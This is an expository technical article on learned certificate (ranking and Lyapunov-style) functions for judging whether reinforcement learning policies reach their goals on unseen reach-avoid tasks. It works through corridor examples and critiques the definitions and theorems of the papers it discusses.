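# Learned Certificate Functions for Checking Whether Reinforcement Learning Policies Reach Their Goals on Unseen Tasks

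## Judging a policy on tasks it was not trained on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for how well they turn out, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation the program can meet. Such policies control robot arms and simulated vehicles, but they often do badly on tasks that differ only slightly from those in training.

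Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) trained a policy to bring a simulated car to its goal on five parking tasks, then tested it on fifteen new ones in which the start or the goal was a little further along. Their paper, *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, proposes using a learned function that scores every moment of the drive to determine whether the car will reach the goal on the new tasks and, if it does not, where in the drive it went wrong.

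### States, runs and tasks

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For this car it consists of four numbers: two for position, one for orientation and one for velocity. An action is what the policy sets at each step, here a velocity and a steering direction. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $P$ for the rule of motion that turns a state and an action into the next state. Then

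$$s_{t+1} = P(s_t, \pi(s_t)),$$

and the sequence $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ that results is a run, or trajectory.

Because $P$ returns exactly one next state, the dynamics are deterministic. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), who built the original parking environment, point out in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* that the starting state and the policy then fix the entire run. A second test from the same start repeats the first exactly, so the tester's remaining uncertainty is only about untried starts and tasks. Assuming deterministic dynamics keeps the definitions simple, although real cars skid and real sensors are noisy.

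In Inala and colleagues' environment, a car starts between two stationary cars and has to get out into the next lane without hitting either. This is easy when the gap is wide, but in a narrow gap the car has to go back and forth several times, and policies trained with standard reinforcement learning on wider gaps failed on narrower ones. Subramanian and colleagues kept the car but had it drive from a starting position to a goal position, in some versions past an obstacle. The start, the goal or both shift by a fixed distance from each task to the next. *Certification-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, the 2025 workshop version of the work by Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, still calls the environment Car-Parking.

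Each of these jobs is a reach-avoid task, defined by a set $G$ of goal states, a probability distribution $\eta$ over starting states, and a set $X_u$ of unsafe states, such as those in which the car touches the obstacle. A run satisfies the task if it starts from a state drawn from $\eta$, is in $G$ at some step $T$, and stays outside $X_u$ at every step up to and including $T$. Subramanian and colleagues also assume that unsafe states are sinks, which a run can never leave, so a car that has hit the obstacle cannot back off and continue to the goal.

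The definition allows any finite $T$, but tests have a deadline. Episodes in the car environment last 30 steps, so a tester records a failure both for a policy that would have arrived at step 35 and for one that would have circled forever.

A task is unseen if it belongs to the same family as the training tasks but was not used to train the policy or the scoring function that will judge it. Success on unseen tasks without further practice is called zero-shot generalisation. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict definition, under which the policy gets no additional training on the test tasks and no data from them. The policy may still receive a description of the new task. For example, a parking policy can take the coordinates of the new goal as an input, and the test remains zero-shot as long as the car has made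 no practice drives there.

### Counting successes

The usual way to measure zero-shot generalisation is to set some tasks aside, run the policy on them, and report how often it succeeds. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took large robot policies that could already attempt many tasks, trained them further on a selection, and measured success rates on tasks outside it. They used these rates to show that training on more tasks, and more varied ones, carries over better to new tasks. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), a study of policies that must handle new tasks without retraining, uses ten runs on each of the 45 tasks in one of its two benchmark suites and scores each run as a success or failure.

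Still, the choice of what to count can determine which kind of policy looks better. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) returns to the tight parking spot to compare small state-machine programs with neural networks. Training used gaps between 12.0 and 13.5 units, testing used gaps between 11.0 and 12.0, and every trained model faced 100 starting states. On average, the networks solved 18% of the test starts and the programs 16%. But two of the thirty programs solved all 100 test starts, and none of the fifteen networks did. The programs' success rate also fell less from training to test, by 10 percentage points compared with 68 for the networks.

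Rajabpour and colleagues lean towards the programs, though they note that the plain test success rate favours the networks. The perfect scores are weak evidence, because if each network had the same two-in-thirty chance of a perfect score, a batch of fifteen would still contain no perfect model about a third of the time.

The drop in performance from training to test is called the generalisation gap. A known problem with this measure is that a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap only as a supplement to test performance, and they concede that the best measure is unclear. This is partly because benchmark tasks are often quite unlike the jobs people eventually want done, so even an accurate success rate on the benchmark may not show how well a policy would do those jobs.

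Subramanian and colleagues also object that reliable conclusions require a large number of test tasks. They consider it a more fundamental problem that a success count does not identify the state-action pairs that caused a failure, which leaves the developer with nothing to act on.

Comparing policies reliably can take many test tasks. Suppose one policy solves twelve of the fifteen new parking tasks and another solves nine. If those fifteen were a random draw from a large pool, a standard 95% interval for the success rate on the whole pool would run from about 55% to 93% for the first policy and from about 36% to 80% for the second. The intervals overlap so much that fifteen tasks are too few to tell which policy is better.

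Running more trials is easy in a simulator. Fifteen drives of 30 steps take only 450 simulated steps, and a tester can easily run a thousand more tasks. It is harder on hardware, because each trial occupies a real robot for as long as it lasts. Readers often cannot judge whether a published rate is based on enough trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, found that only 70 of the 113 papers give the number of trials used to calculate a reported rate.

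More drives on the same tasks also can't replace tests on more tasks. If we ran a thousand drives on three new parking tasks, each from a slightly different start, we would learn a lot about those three tasks but very little about a fourth.

One response is to measure more in each run than whether it succeeded. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does this when comparing robot policies, combining more detailed performance measures with statistical tests that can stop early, so that fewer runs are needed. The certificate method could in principle also get more information from each run, because it gives a reading at every state. It is unclear how much these readings add, since thirty readings from one drive are not equivalent to thirty independent drives.

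*SPECOLA* (2026), a tool that checks robot runs against formal requirements, helps diagnose failures by measuring each requirement separately. In a bowl-stacking test, one policy succeeded on 19 of 25 layouts, and the benchmark gave all six failures the same partial score. The full goal had six requirements, including that the bowls stay upright, that they sit centred on one another and that the arms return to where they began. The tool's measurements show which of these each failed run missed and by how much, which the identical scores did not.

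A tester who counts successes also has the recording of each drive and can look up the step at which the car hit the obstacle. But the recording does not show which decision caused the crash. The car may hit the obstacle at step 14 because it turned too late at step 6, and everything between those steps can look normal. Subramanian's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, a 2026 outline of doctoral research, grants that success rates on held-out tasks are useful but says they give "only a coarse empirical picture". In the more ambitious workshop version, Subramanian and colleagues hoped that developers could use the flagged state-action pairs to retrain and repair a policy.

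They also wrote, in 2025 and again in 2026, that to their knowledge nobody had proposed a principled way to evaluate and compare how well policies generalise, but that claim is now too strong. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a principled way to judge whether a policy will do well on new tasks. It uses a limited number of runs on each of several sampled tasks to compute a lower bound on the policy's performance for each task, then combines these bounds into a single guarantee for unseen tasks, at a stated confidence level. The guarantee holds only if the unseen tasks come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. The method also does not locate the step at which a failed run went wrong, so the case for certificates is strongest for diagnosing failures.

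### The certificate idea

A certificate function assigns a number to every state, roughly a measure of how much of the job remains. The number has to stay at or above zero while the car is safe, fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the car reaches the goal, and be negative in every unsafe state. A run that obeys these rules must reach the goal, because a number that keeps falling by at least a fixed amount cannot stay above zero forever. Engineers have long used such functions to prove that a particular controller does its job, but Subramanian and colleagues use them to compare policies on unseen tasks. They train a neural network to behave like a certificate on demonstrations, which are example runs on the training tasks, and add a rule that ties the numbers for each task to those for the next. Then they run several policies on unseen tasks and count the states at which the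 rules fail. They judge that a policy with a lower share of violations generalises better, and they use the violations to locate where in a run progress stopped or safety broke down. However, the proof covers only runs on which the rules hold, and it does not establish whether a network fitted to five tasks still measures progress correctly on the sixth.

### A corridor to calculate with

The car example is awkward to work through by hand, so here is a much smaller one. A corridor has positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The state is the current position, and the goal is position 0. The two actions are moving one place towards the goal and moving one place away from it. The policy always moves towards the goal, and the run ends when it arrives. There are no obstacles, so for now the set of unsafe states is empty.

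Task $i$ starts at position $5 + i$ for $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, so task 0 produces the run 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. As in one of the car families, the goal stays fixed and the start shifts, here moving back one place with each task. The policy clearly succeeds on every task, which makes the corridor a useful check because we know the right verdict before any candidate function scores a run.

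## Why a function that keeps falling forces a policy to its goal

Write $s'$ for the state that follows $s$ when the policy acts. A function $V$ on the states is a ranking function for the policy if it meets two conditions at the states the policy can reach:

$$V(s) \ge 0 \quad \text{up to and including the first goal state,}$$

$$V(s) - V(s') \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{at every state before the goal.}$$

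The first condition bounds the function from below. The second is the decrease condition, whose margin $\varepsilon$ is the same positive number at every state.

Suppose a run starts at $s_0$ and its first $n$ states, $s_0$ to $s_{n-1}$, all lie outside the goal. Each of the first $n$ steps lowered the value by at least $\varepsilon$, so

$$V(s_n) \le V(s_0) - n\varepsilon.$$

The left side is at least 0 because of the floor, so $n\varepsilon \le V(s_0)$, or $n \le V(s_0)/\varepsilon$. A run that never reached the goal would violate this inequality once $n$ was large enough, so every run reaches the goal within $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ steps.

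Subramanian and colleagues prove the same bound but round $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ up to a whole number. Rounding down is also correct, because the number of steps is a whole number that cannot exceed $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$.

In the corridor, $V(x) = x$ works with $\varepsilon = 1$. The value at position 5 is 5, so the policy needs at most five steps, and it takes exactly five. The bound for task $i$ is $5 + i$, which is also exact.

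Other functions also prove arrival but give looser bounds. For example, $V(x) = x^2$ falls by $2x - 1$ when the policy moves from $x$ to $x - 1$. The smallest fall is 1, at position 1, so the margin is 1 and the bound from position 5 is 25 steps, five times the actual number.

Suppose the policy has a fault that makes it turn back at position 3. Its run from 5 is then 5, 4, 3, 4, 3 and so on. A ranking function would have to satisfy both $V(4) \ge V(3) + \varepsilon$ and $V(3) \ge V(4) + \varepsilon$. Adding the two gives $0 \ge 2\varepsilon$, which is impossible because $\varepsilon$ is positive. A policy that gets stuck in a loop therefore has no certificate.

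### Why the floor and the margin are both needed

If $V$ has no lower bound, it can keep falling forever. Suppose a policy in a corridor always moves away from the goal, and let $V(x) = -x$, where $x$ is the distance from the goal. The value falls by exactly 1 at every step, but the policy never reaches the goal.

The same mistake is easy to make with computer programs. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, discuss a loop that adds 1 to $x$ for as long as $x$ is smaller than $y$ or smaller than $z$. The loop always stops, and $-x$ falls on every pass, but $-x$ has no floor and so proves nothing. A function that does prove it is

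$$\max(y - x, 0) + \max(z - x, 0),$$

which cannot go below zero and falls by at least 1 on every pass. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ start at 5, −3 and 10, its values are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, the same as those of the corridor.

Without a fixed margin, the falls can shrink too quickly for the policy to reach its goal. A car one metre from its goal that covers half the remaining distance at each step moves 1/2 metre, then 1/4, then 1/8. After $n$ steps it has covered $1 - 2^{-n}$ metres, which is always less than one, so it never arrives even though the remaining distance is never negative and falls at every step.

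A worse case in the corridor occurs when the policy again moves away from the goal and $V(x) = 2^{-x}$. This function is positive everywhere and falls at every step, even though the policy is getting further from the goal. Falling values are therefore evidence of progress only if each fall is at least some fixed positive amount.

### From programs and from physics

Computer scientists worked out this argument to show that programs stop. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a function to each point of a program's flowchart and required its value to fall with every command. The values had to come from a well-ordered set, such as the positive integers, in which no sequence can decrease for ever. If the value falls with every command and cannot fall for ever, the program must stop. Floyd described this as proving termination, "a global property of a flowchart, by local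 arguments". Each command can be checked separately, without following a whole execution.

Floyd credited the ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. In *A large routine*, Wiedijk traces them further back, to a June 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a program for computing factorials stops.

Floyd's version has no $\varepsilon$ because its values are whole numbers, which must fall by at least 1 whenever they fall. Real numbers between 0 and 1 can keep decreasing forever, as the halving car shows, and the margin $\varepsilon$ rules this out. Dividing $V$ by $\varepsilon$ and rounding down gives a whole number that falls by at least 1 at every step, so the result is one of Floyd's functions.

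Control engineers have a similar tool, which comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. A weight on a spring with friction loses energy until it comes to rest. Lyapunov saw that a proof that a system comes to rest can use any function that behaves like energy, even if it isn't the true energy.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) defines a Lyapunov function for discrete-time systems as a continuous function $V$ that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and satisfies $V(s') < V(s)$ at every state $s$ except the target, where $s'$ is the next state. If such a function exists, runs that start close to the target stay close and converge to it.

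A policy can converge to its goal without reaching it. A car that halves its remaining distance to the target at each step never arrives, even though that distance is a valid Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function doesn't have to fall by a minimum amount at each step, so on its own it shows only that the policy approaches its goal in the limit, whereas a ranking function shows that the policy reaches it in finitely many steps.

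The gap closes if the goal is a region instead of a point. Suppose the car counts as having arrived once it is within 10 centimetres of the target. Outside that region each step covers more than 5 centimetres, so the distance is a ranking function with a margin of 0.05 metres. The bound from one metre away is 20 steps, though the car needs only four. Trained policies often settle near the target and not exactly on it, so Long and colleagues similarly check their condition only outside a small ball around the target.

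Lyapunov functions also cover what happens after the system reaches the goal, but ranking functions do not. A car that drives through the goal region at full speed and hits a wall one step later has a valid ranking function, and it has succeeded under the definition of a reach-avoid task. For parking, one would want to add a speed limit to the definition of the goal.

### Keeping out of unsafe states

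$V$ must be negative at every unsafe state, so a run whose value is at least 0 at every state up to the goal cannot have passed through an unsafe one. The arrival state is also safe because Subramanian and colleagues assume that the goal region lies entirely within the safe states.

In the corridor, for example, take task 0, which starts at position 5, and make position 8 unsafe. Let $V(x) = x$ for positions 0 to 7 and $V(8) = -1$. The policy that moves towards the goal still satisfies every condition. A policy that moves away visits 5, 6, 7 and 8, with values 5, 6, 7 and −1. The last step, the crash, is a fall of 8, the largest on the run. Under the decrease condition alone, this step would count as excellent progress, and only the floor rules it out.

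The argument also depends on the values of $V$ at states outside the run. If a badly fitted $V$ were positive at some unsafe states, a run could pass through them while $V$ stayed non-negative throughout.

Giving unsafe states negative values can force a continuous function, such as a neural network, to drop steeply over a very short distance. A state 20 steps from the goal needs a value of at least $20\varepsilon$, but if the car is passing very close to the obstacle at that moment, a collision state a few centimetres away needs a value below 0. Giving unsafe states high values instead avoids this steep drop, and a run that starts low and only falls can never reach them.

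### Every state the policy can reach

The argument proves that a policy reaches its goal only if both conditions hold at every state the policy can reach from any permitted start. Suppose a corridor policy moves towards the goal everywhere except at position 40, where it moves away. The runs on tasks 0 to 34 never pass through position 40, so they all satisfy the conditions with $V(x) = x$ and do not reveal the fault. Task 35 starts at position 40, and the policy moves back and forth between 40 and 41 for ever.

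Listing all reachable states is usually impossible for a car with continuous position and speed, but $V$ can define a set of states that is enough to check. If both conditions hold at every state where $V$ is at most some number $c$, a run that starts in this set can't leave it before reaching the goal, because every step lowers $V$. States outside the set don't affect these runs. In the corridor, checking positions 0 to 20 is enough to settle tasks 0 to 15 together, despite the fault at position 40.

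Giacobbe and colleagues train a small network so that its output falls along recorded executions of a program. Because these executions are only a sample, they accept the network as a ranking function only after a solver has proved that its output falls along every possible execution. The theorem of Subramanian and colleagues proves only that the demonstrations solve their tasks.

### The number of steps left is a certificate

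Conversely, every successful policy has a certificate. Suppose a policy reaches the goal from every state it can get into, and let $V(s)$ be the number of steps it still needs from $s$. This number is never negative and falls by exactly 1 with each step, so $V$ is a ranking function with margin 1. If the policy also avoids all unsafe states, we can set $V$ to −1 there without affecting this property, because the policy never visits them. Failing to find a certificate therefore does not show that the policy fails.

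Floyd called the number of steps until termination the most obvious choice of ranking function, and added that a suitable upper bound on it also works. The arrival proof shows that every ranking function with margin 1 is such an upper bound, so the step count is the smallest one. But finding the step count from a state generally requires running the policy from there, and a tester who has done that for every state no longer needs a certificate.

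Reinforcement learning often produces something close to this count anyway. Many training methods learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward or cost from each state under the current policy. They usually discount the future, multiplying a cost that lies $j$ steps ahead by $\gamma^j$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If every step before the goal costs 1, the total cost from $k$ steps away is

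$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} = \frac{1 - \gamma^k}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Without discounting this would simply be $k$, the number of steps left. With discounting, the step from $k$ to $k - 1$ lowers the total by only $\gamma^{k-1}$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the numbers are:

| Steps left | Discounted cost | Fall at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 9.58 | 0.047 |
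| 100 | 10.00 | 0.00003 |

The cost never exceeds 10, so states far from the goal all have nearly the same value. If no start is more than 30 steps away, 0.047 is a valid margin, but it gives a bound of 203 steps for reaching the goal from 30 steps away. If the starts can be arbitrarily far away, no single margin works.

In this simple case, the formula $k = \ln(1 - (1-\gamma)V)/\ln\gamma$ undoes the discount and recovers the exact step count. This requires an exact value function, and a learned one contains errors. At 30 steps from the goal, an error of 0.03 at each of two consecutive states, in opposite directions, is enough to turn the fall into a rise.

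When costs vary from step to step, even an exact discounted value function can rise along a successful run. Long and colleagues start from an identity which, with $\ell$ for the cost of the current step, can be written as

$$V(s') - V(s) = -\frac{\ell - (1-\gamma)V(s)}{\gamma}.$$

The value falls only if the current cost is greater than $(1-\gamma)V(s)$. Suppose a run has two steps left, the first with cost 0.1 and the second with cost 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.1$ before the first step and 10 after it. The value rises even though the policy has moved closer to its goal, because the cost of the second step is no longer discounted.

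### Random environments

In a random environment, the value may not fall at every step. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so the policy moves one place towards the goal with probability 0.8 and slips one place back with probability 0.2. With $V(x) = x$, the value sometimes rises by 1, but on average it changes by $-0.8 + 0.2 = -0.6$ per step. This average fall can replace the margin. The run reaches the goal with probability 1, and the expected number of steps from position 5 is at most $5/0.6$, or about 8.3.

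Mathematicians call a random quantity a supermartingale if its expected next value is never higher than its present one. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use one to prove that a policy reaches its goal safely with at least a chosen probability $p$. Their function must satisfy four conditions:

- It is never negative.
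- It is at most 1 at every starting state.
- It is at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever its value is at most $1/(1-p)$, its expected value falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in one step.

The proof follows the function's value along a run and freezes it when the run reaches the goal or the value climbs to $1/(1-p)$. Since the expected value falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step until then, one of the two happens with probability 1. The frozen value is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below, so by a standard inequality it reaches a level $\lambda$ with probability at most $1/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 1/(1-p)$, this probability is at most $1-p$, so the run reaches the goal first with probability at least $p$.

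The success probability that can be proved depends heavily on the choice of function. Suppose the slippery corridor has an unsafe state at position 10 and the policy starts at 5. The function $V(x) = x/5$ is 1 at the start and 2 at the unsafe state, which proves a success probability of only 50%. The function $V(x) = 2^{x-5}$ is also 1 at the start, but it is 32 at the unsafe state. Its expected value falls by a fifth at each step, so it is valid, and it proves about 97%. The true probability is about 99.9%. However, the exponential function gives a much looser bound on the expected duration. Its smallest expected fall is 0.0125, at position 1, so its bound is 80 steps, compared with 8.3 for the linear function.

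Žikelić and colleagues trained networks to satisfy the conditions and used a program to check those conditions over the whole state space. The highest probabilities they could prove were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. These are lower bounds, so the policies may do better. The method they compared against first proved arrival, then worked out what that implied for safety. It reached 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third, which suggests that the function must account for unsafe states from the start.

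The method cannot prove a probability of exactly 1 when there are unsafe states, because $1/(1-p)$ is undefined at $p = 1$. If there are no unsafe states, the safety condition no longer applies, and showing that the function's expected value falls at every state outside the goal is enough to prove that the policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses a related proof in which the value converges either to 0 or to a number at or above some danger level. Every state outside the goal has a value clearly above 0, so a run whose value converges to 0 must enter the goal. The same step showed that the halving car arrives once its goal is a region.

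### Letting the value rise for a while

Even without randomness, a good policy may have to move away from its goal first. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth to gather speed before it can stand upright, and most of the simple measures of progress rise and fall with each swing. The number of steps left to the goal would still fall steadily, but a network may have trouble learning it.

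Long and colleagues therefore relax the decrease condition. They look at the next $M$ states of the run, $s_1$ to $s_M$, and require

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma_i V(s_i) < V(s),$$

where the weights $\sigma_i$ are non-negative and average at least 1. If all $M$ future values were at least $V(s)$, their weighted average would be too, so at least one of them must be lower. The proof jumps to that state and repeats the argument from there. The value may rise between jumps, but it falls from one jump to the next. If each jump also lowers it by at least $\varepsilon$, there can be at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ jumps of at most $M$ steps each, so the run arrives within $M V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ steps.

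Suppose a badly fitted function gives the corridor positions 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 the values 5, 5.5, 3, 2, 1, 0. The ordinary condition fails at the first step, where the value rises. With $M = 2$ and weights 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average at position 5 is $(0.4 \times 5.5 + 1.6 \times 3)/2 = 3.5$, which is below 5. The multi-step condition also holds at the other positions, so the rise at the first step doesn't invalidate the certificate.

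One can turn such a function back into an ordinary certificate. Adding 0.8 times the next value to each value gives 9.4, 7.9, 4.6, 2.8, 1, 0, which falls at every step. The factor 0.8 is half of the second weight, and the same method works whenever $M$ is 2 and the weights are fixed and average 1. Long and colleagues propose a different sum, whose factor would have to be below 0.2 here. That sum can fail to decrease, and with a factor of 0.1 it rises from 5.55 to 5.8 on the first step. Their main theorem does not depend on this sum.

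One way to build a certificate for a trained policy is to start with the policy's own value function and add a correction computed by a neural network. A second network chooses, for each state, the weights for averaging the certificate's later values. The two networks are trained together on simulated runs, with a penalty wherever the weighted average is not at least 2% below the current value.

The idea of adding a correction to the value function comes from linear systems, where its effect can be calculated. In the system $x' = 2x + u$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$, the state $x$ doubles at each step unless the action $u$ counteracts it. The policy with the lowest discounted cost brings $x$ to zero only if $\gamma$ is above 1/3, because heavier discounting gives too little weight to the later costs of letting $x$ grow. An earlier one-step test, which also adds a correction to the value function,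 can prove that the policy brings $x$ to zero only for $\gamma$ above 0.81. Looking two steps ahead lowers the limit to 0.62, and looking further brings it closer to 1/3. The remaining gap is due to the tests, since the value function in this example is a multiple of $x^2$ and already falls whenever the policy brings $x$ to zero.

For policies trained by reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues looked 15 steps ahead on the pendulum and 20 on a cart that has to swing up a pole. The condition held at every state they checked, 10,000 random states for the pendulum and a million for the cart. They left out one cart policy that failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states.

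Passing the check on sampled states is strong evidence but not a proof. If 10,000 random states all pass, the share of failing states could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, and many runs might pass through that small region. Looking further ahead also makes the condition easier to satisfy, even with an uninformative function. If $M$ is large enough for every run to reach the target and stay there, any function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere passes when all the weight is on the last state. The function then adds nothing to what the simulation already shows. Long and colleagues concede that they don't know how to find the smallest $M$ that suffices.

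They did obtain full proofs in a second set of experiments, where they trained the policy and the certificate together and looked at most three steps ahead. For a pendulum, the region from which they could prove convergence more than doubled in size, from 42.9 with the ordinary condition to 89.6 with three steps. For a path-following vehicle and a simplified drone, it grew by about 10%. They trained a separate policy with each condition, so part of the gain may come from better policies rather than the relaxed condition.

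The two pendulums also have motors of very different strengths. In the sampled check, the motor supplies at most a fifth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum level, so the policy has to swing it up. In the experiments with proofs, the motor supplies about eight times the torque needed and can lift the pendulum directly. Only the sampled check covers the harder swing-up problem, where it matters most that the value is allowed to rise.

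## One certificate for a whole family of tasks

In the corridor, $V(x) = x$ worked for every task because only the start changed. If the goal changes too, one function of the position may not be enough. Going from position 5 to position 0 requires values that decrease towards position 0, while going from 0 to 5 requires values that decrease towards position 5. Subramanian and colleagues therefore give their certificate two inputs, the state and the task number. The number gives information about a task without demonstrations only if the tasks follow one another by a fixed rule.

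### How each task produces the next

An inductive task family consists of a base task and two update rules. The base task $\mathcal{T}_0 = (G_0, \eta_0, X_u)$ is an ordinary reach-avoid task with goal region $G_0$, starting-state distribution $\eta_0$, and unsafe set $X_u$. One rule maps each task's goal region to the next task's, and the other does the same for the starting-state distribution. Applying them repeatedly gives an infinite sequence $\mathcal{T}_0, \mathcal{T}_1, \mathcal{T}_2, \ldots$ The unsafe set is the same in every task, and every starting state and goal region must lie outside it.

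The shifting car tasks form three such families. In one, both the start and the goal shift, and Subramanian and colleagues describe both as moving left by one unit. If we write $d$ for the fixed shift, their formulas are $\eta_{i+1}(s) = \eta_i(s + (d, 0))$ and $G_{i+1} = G_i + (d, 0)$. These would move the start and the goal in opposite directions, because adding $d$ inside the brackets shifts a distribution by $-d$. This is presumably a notation error.

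In the workshop version, Subramanian and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot arm that moves a tower of boxes from one place to another, one box at a time. Task $i$ starts with the top $i$ boxes already moved and ends with $i + 1$ boxes moved, so each task ends in the arrangement from which the next one starts.

### Learning policies for such families

Inala and colleagues had used the phrase "inductive generalization" for something slightly different, a policy's ability to repeat a manoeuvre any number of times. Their parking program repeats its back-and-forth moves for as long as the gap requires.

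Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, looked for the repetition between tasks instead. They suggested that if a fixed rule leads from each task to the next, a fixed rule may also lead from each task's policy to the next policy. Their method, GenRL, first trains a neural network for task 0. It then learns how to change the network's weights from one task to the next. In the experiments the rule for each weight $w$ was

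$$w_{i+1} = a\,w_i + b,$$

where every weight has its own $a$ and $b$. Applying the rule seven times to the first network produces a policy for task 7 without any practice on task 7. GenRL chooses $a$ and $b$ to raise the rewards on all training tasks together, with most emphasis on the tasks that are going worst.

An error in $a$ that is harmless on the training tasks can matter a great deal on distant ones. With $a = 1$, a weight changes by the same amount from each task to the next. With $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, it grows by 10% per task and is 6.7 times its original size after twenty tasks.

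GenRL nevertheless extrapolated well on several families. In the later conference version, Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues trained it on the top four boxes of an eight-box tower, and the arm then moved the other four. In a flat navigation family where both the start and the goal shifted, it trained on six tasks and solved up to 99 unseen ones. With a fixed goal and an obstacle, it solved 22 unseen tasks.

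The same paper includes a family in which neighbouring tasks need different policies. The start moves right from task to task, and the agent must pass through one of two waypoints to reach the goal. Tasks 0 to 4 should use the first waypoint, and later tasks the second. Although tasks 4 and 5 have neighbouring starts, no smooth change of policy leads from one route to the other. GenRL learns to switch policies at a certain task number, but only if the training tasks include examples on both sides of the switch. It found the right threshold and solved seven unseen tasks, while the competing methods hardly generalised. A certificate has the same problem, because demonstrations of tasks 0 to 4 contain no example of the second route.

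### The four conditions

A certificate of correct generalisation is a function $C(s, i)$ of a state $s$ and a task number $i$. Subramanian and colleagues define it relative to a set of demonstrations, which may include several runs for some tasks and none for others. Let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ be a demonstration of task $i$. The conditions are:

1. **Floor.** $C(s, i) \ge 0$ at every safe state $s$ on every demonstration of task $i$.
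2. **Fall within a task.** There is a margin $\varepsilon_i > 0$ such that, at every safe state $s_j$ before the goal, $C(s_j, i) > C(s_{j+1}, i) + \varepsilon_i$ and $C(s_{j+1}, i) \ge 0$.
3. **Fall between tasks.** The value at the goal state of every demonstration of task $i$ is greater than the value at the first state of every demonstration of task $i + 1$.
4. **Unsafe states.** $C(s, i) < 0$ at every unsafe state $s$, for every task number $i$.

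The margin can differ between tasks but is the same for all demonstrations of one task. The first three conditions apply only to states on the demonstrations, while condition 4 applies to every unsafe state, including those far from every demonstration. The workshop version had only three conditions because it had no unsafe states.

Subramanian and colleagues give two different versions of condition 3 in their 2026 paper. Their prose and training loss compare the goal of task $i$ with the start of task $i + 1$, but the formula in their definition compares the goal of task $i$ with the goal of task $i + 1$. They almost certainly mean the first version, since the workshop definition also uses it.

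The difference matters because the printed formula is much easier to satisfy. In the corridor, let

$$C(x, i) = x + \frac{1}{i+1}.$$

The values at the goal are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, decreasing with each task, and every step within a task lowers the value by 1. This function therefore satisfies the printed formula for an infinite family of tasks with a single margin, such as 0.9. But it fails the condition as worded between the first two tasks, because the goal of task 0 has value 1 and the start of task 1 has value 6.5.

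### What the theorem proves

By Theorem 3.3 of the 2026 paper, if a certificate exists for a set of demonstrations, every demonstration in the set solves its task. The proof starts from the first state of any demonstration of task $i$. This state is safe by assumption, so condition 1 gives it a value of at least 0. From any safe state before the goal, condition 2 makes the next value lower by more than $\varepsilon_i$ but still not negative, so the next state is also safe by condition 4. By the argument for ranking functions, the run therefore reaches the goal within $C(s_0, i)/\varepsilon_i$ steps.

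The proof never uses condition 3. One could delete that condition from the definition, and the theorem would still hold.

The theorem confirms that the conditions describe real progress on runs that satisfy them. The developer also learns nothing new from it about the demonstrations, because Subramanian and colleagues obtain them from a planner, a program that searches for runs using the known rule of motion, and label each run according to whether it solves its task.

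The definition requires very little for an unseen task. If there are no demonstrations of task 7, conditions 1 to 3 have no states to apply to, and only condition 4 remains. A function that gives every safe state the value 0 and every unsafe state the value −1 on task 7 then meets the definition, although it cannot distinguish a car at the goal from one that has just set off. If a trained network measures progress better than this on task 7, that is because of how it extrapolates, which Theorem 3.3 does not cover.

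The training set also conflicts with the definition. Subramanian and colleagues include runs that hit the obstacle among the demonstrations because the network needs examples of unsafe states, but no function can satisfy all four conditions on such a run. At the last safe state before the collision, condition 2 requires the next value to be at least 0, and condition 4 requires it to be negative. An exact certificate can therefore exist only for the successful demonstrations.

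### From successful runs back to a certificate

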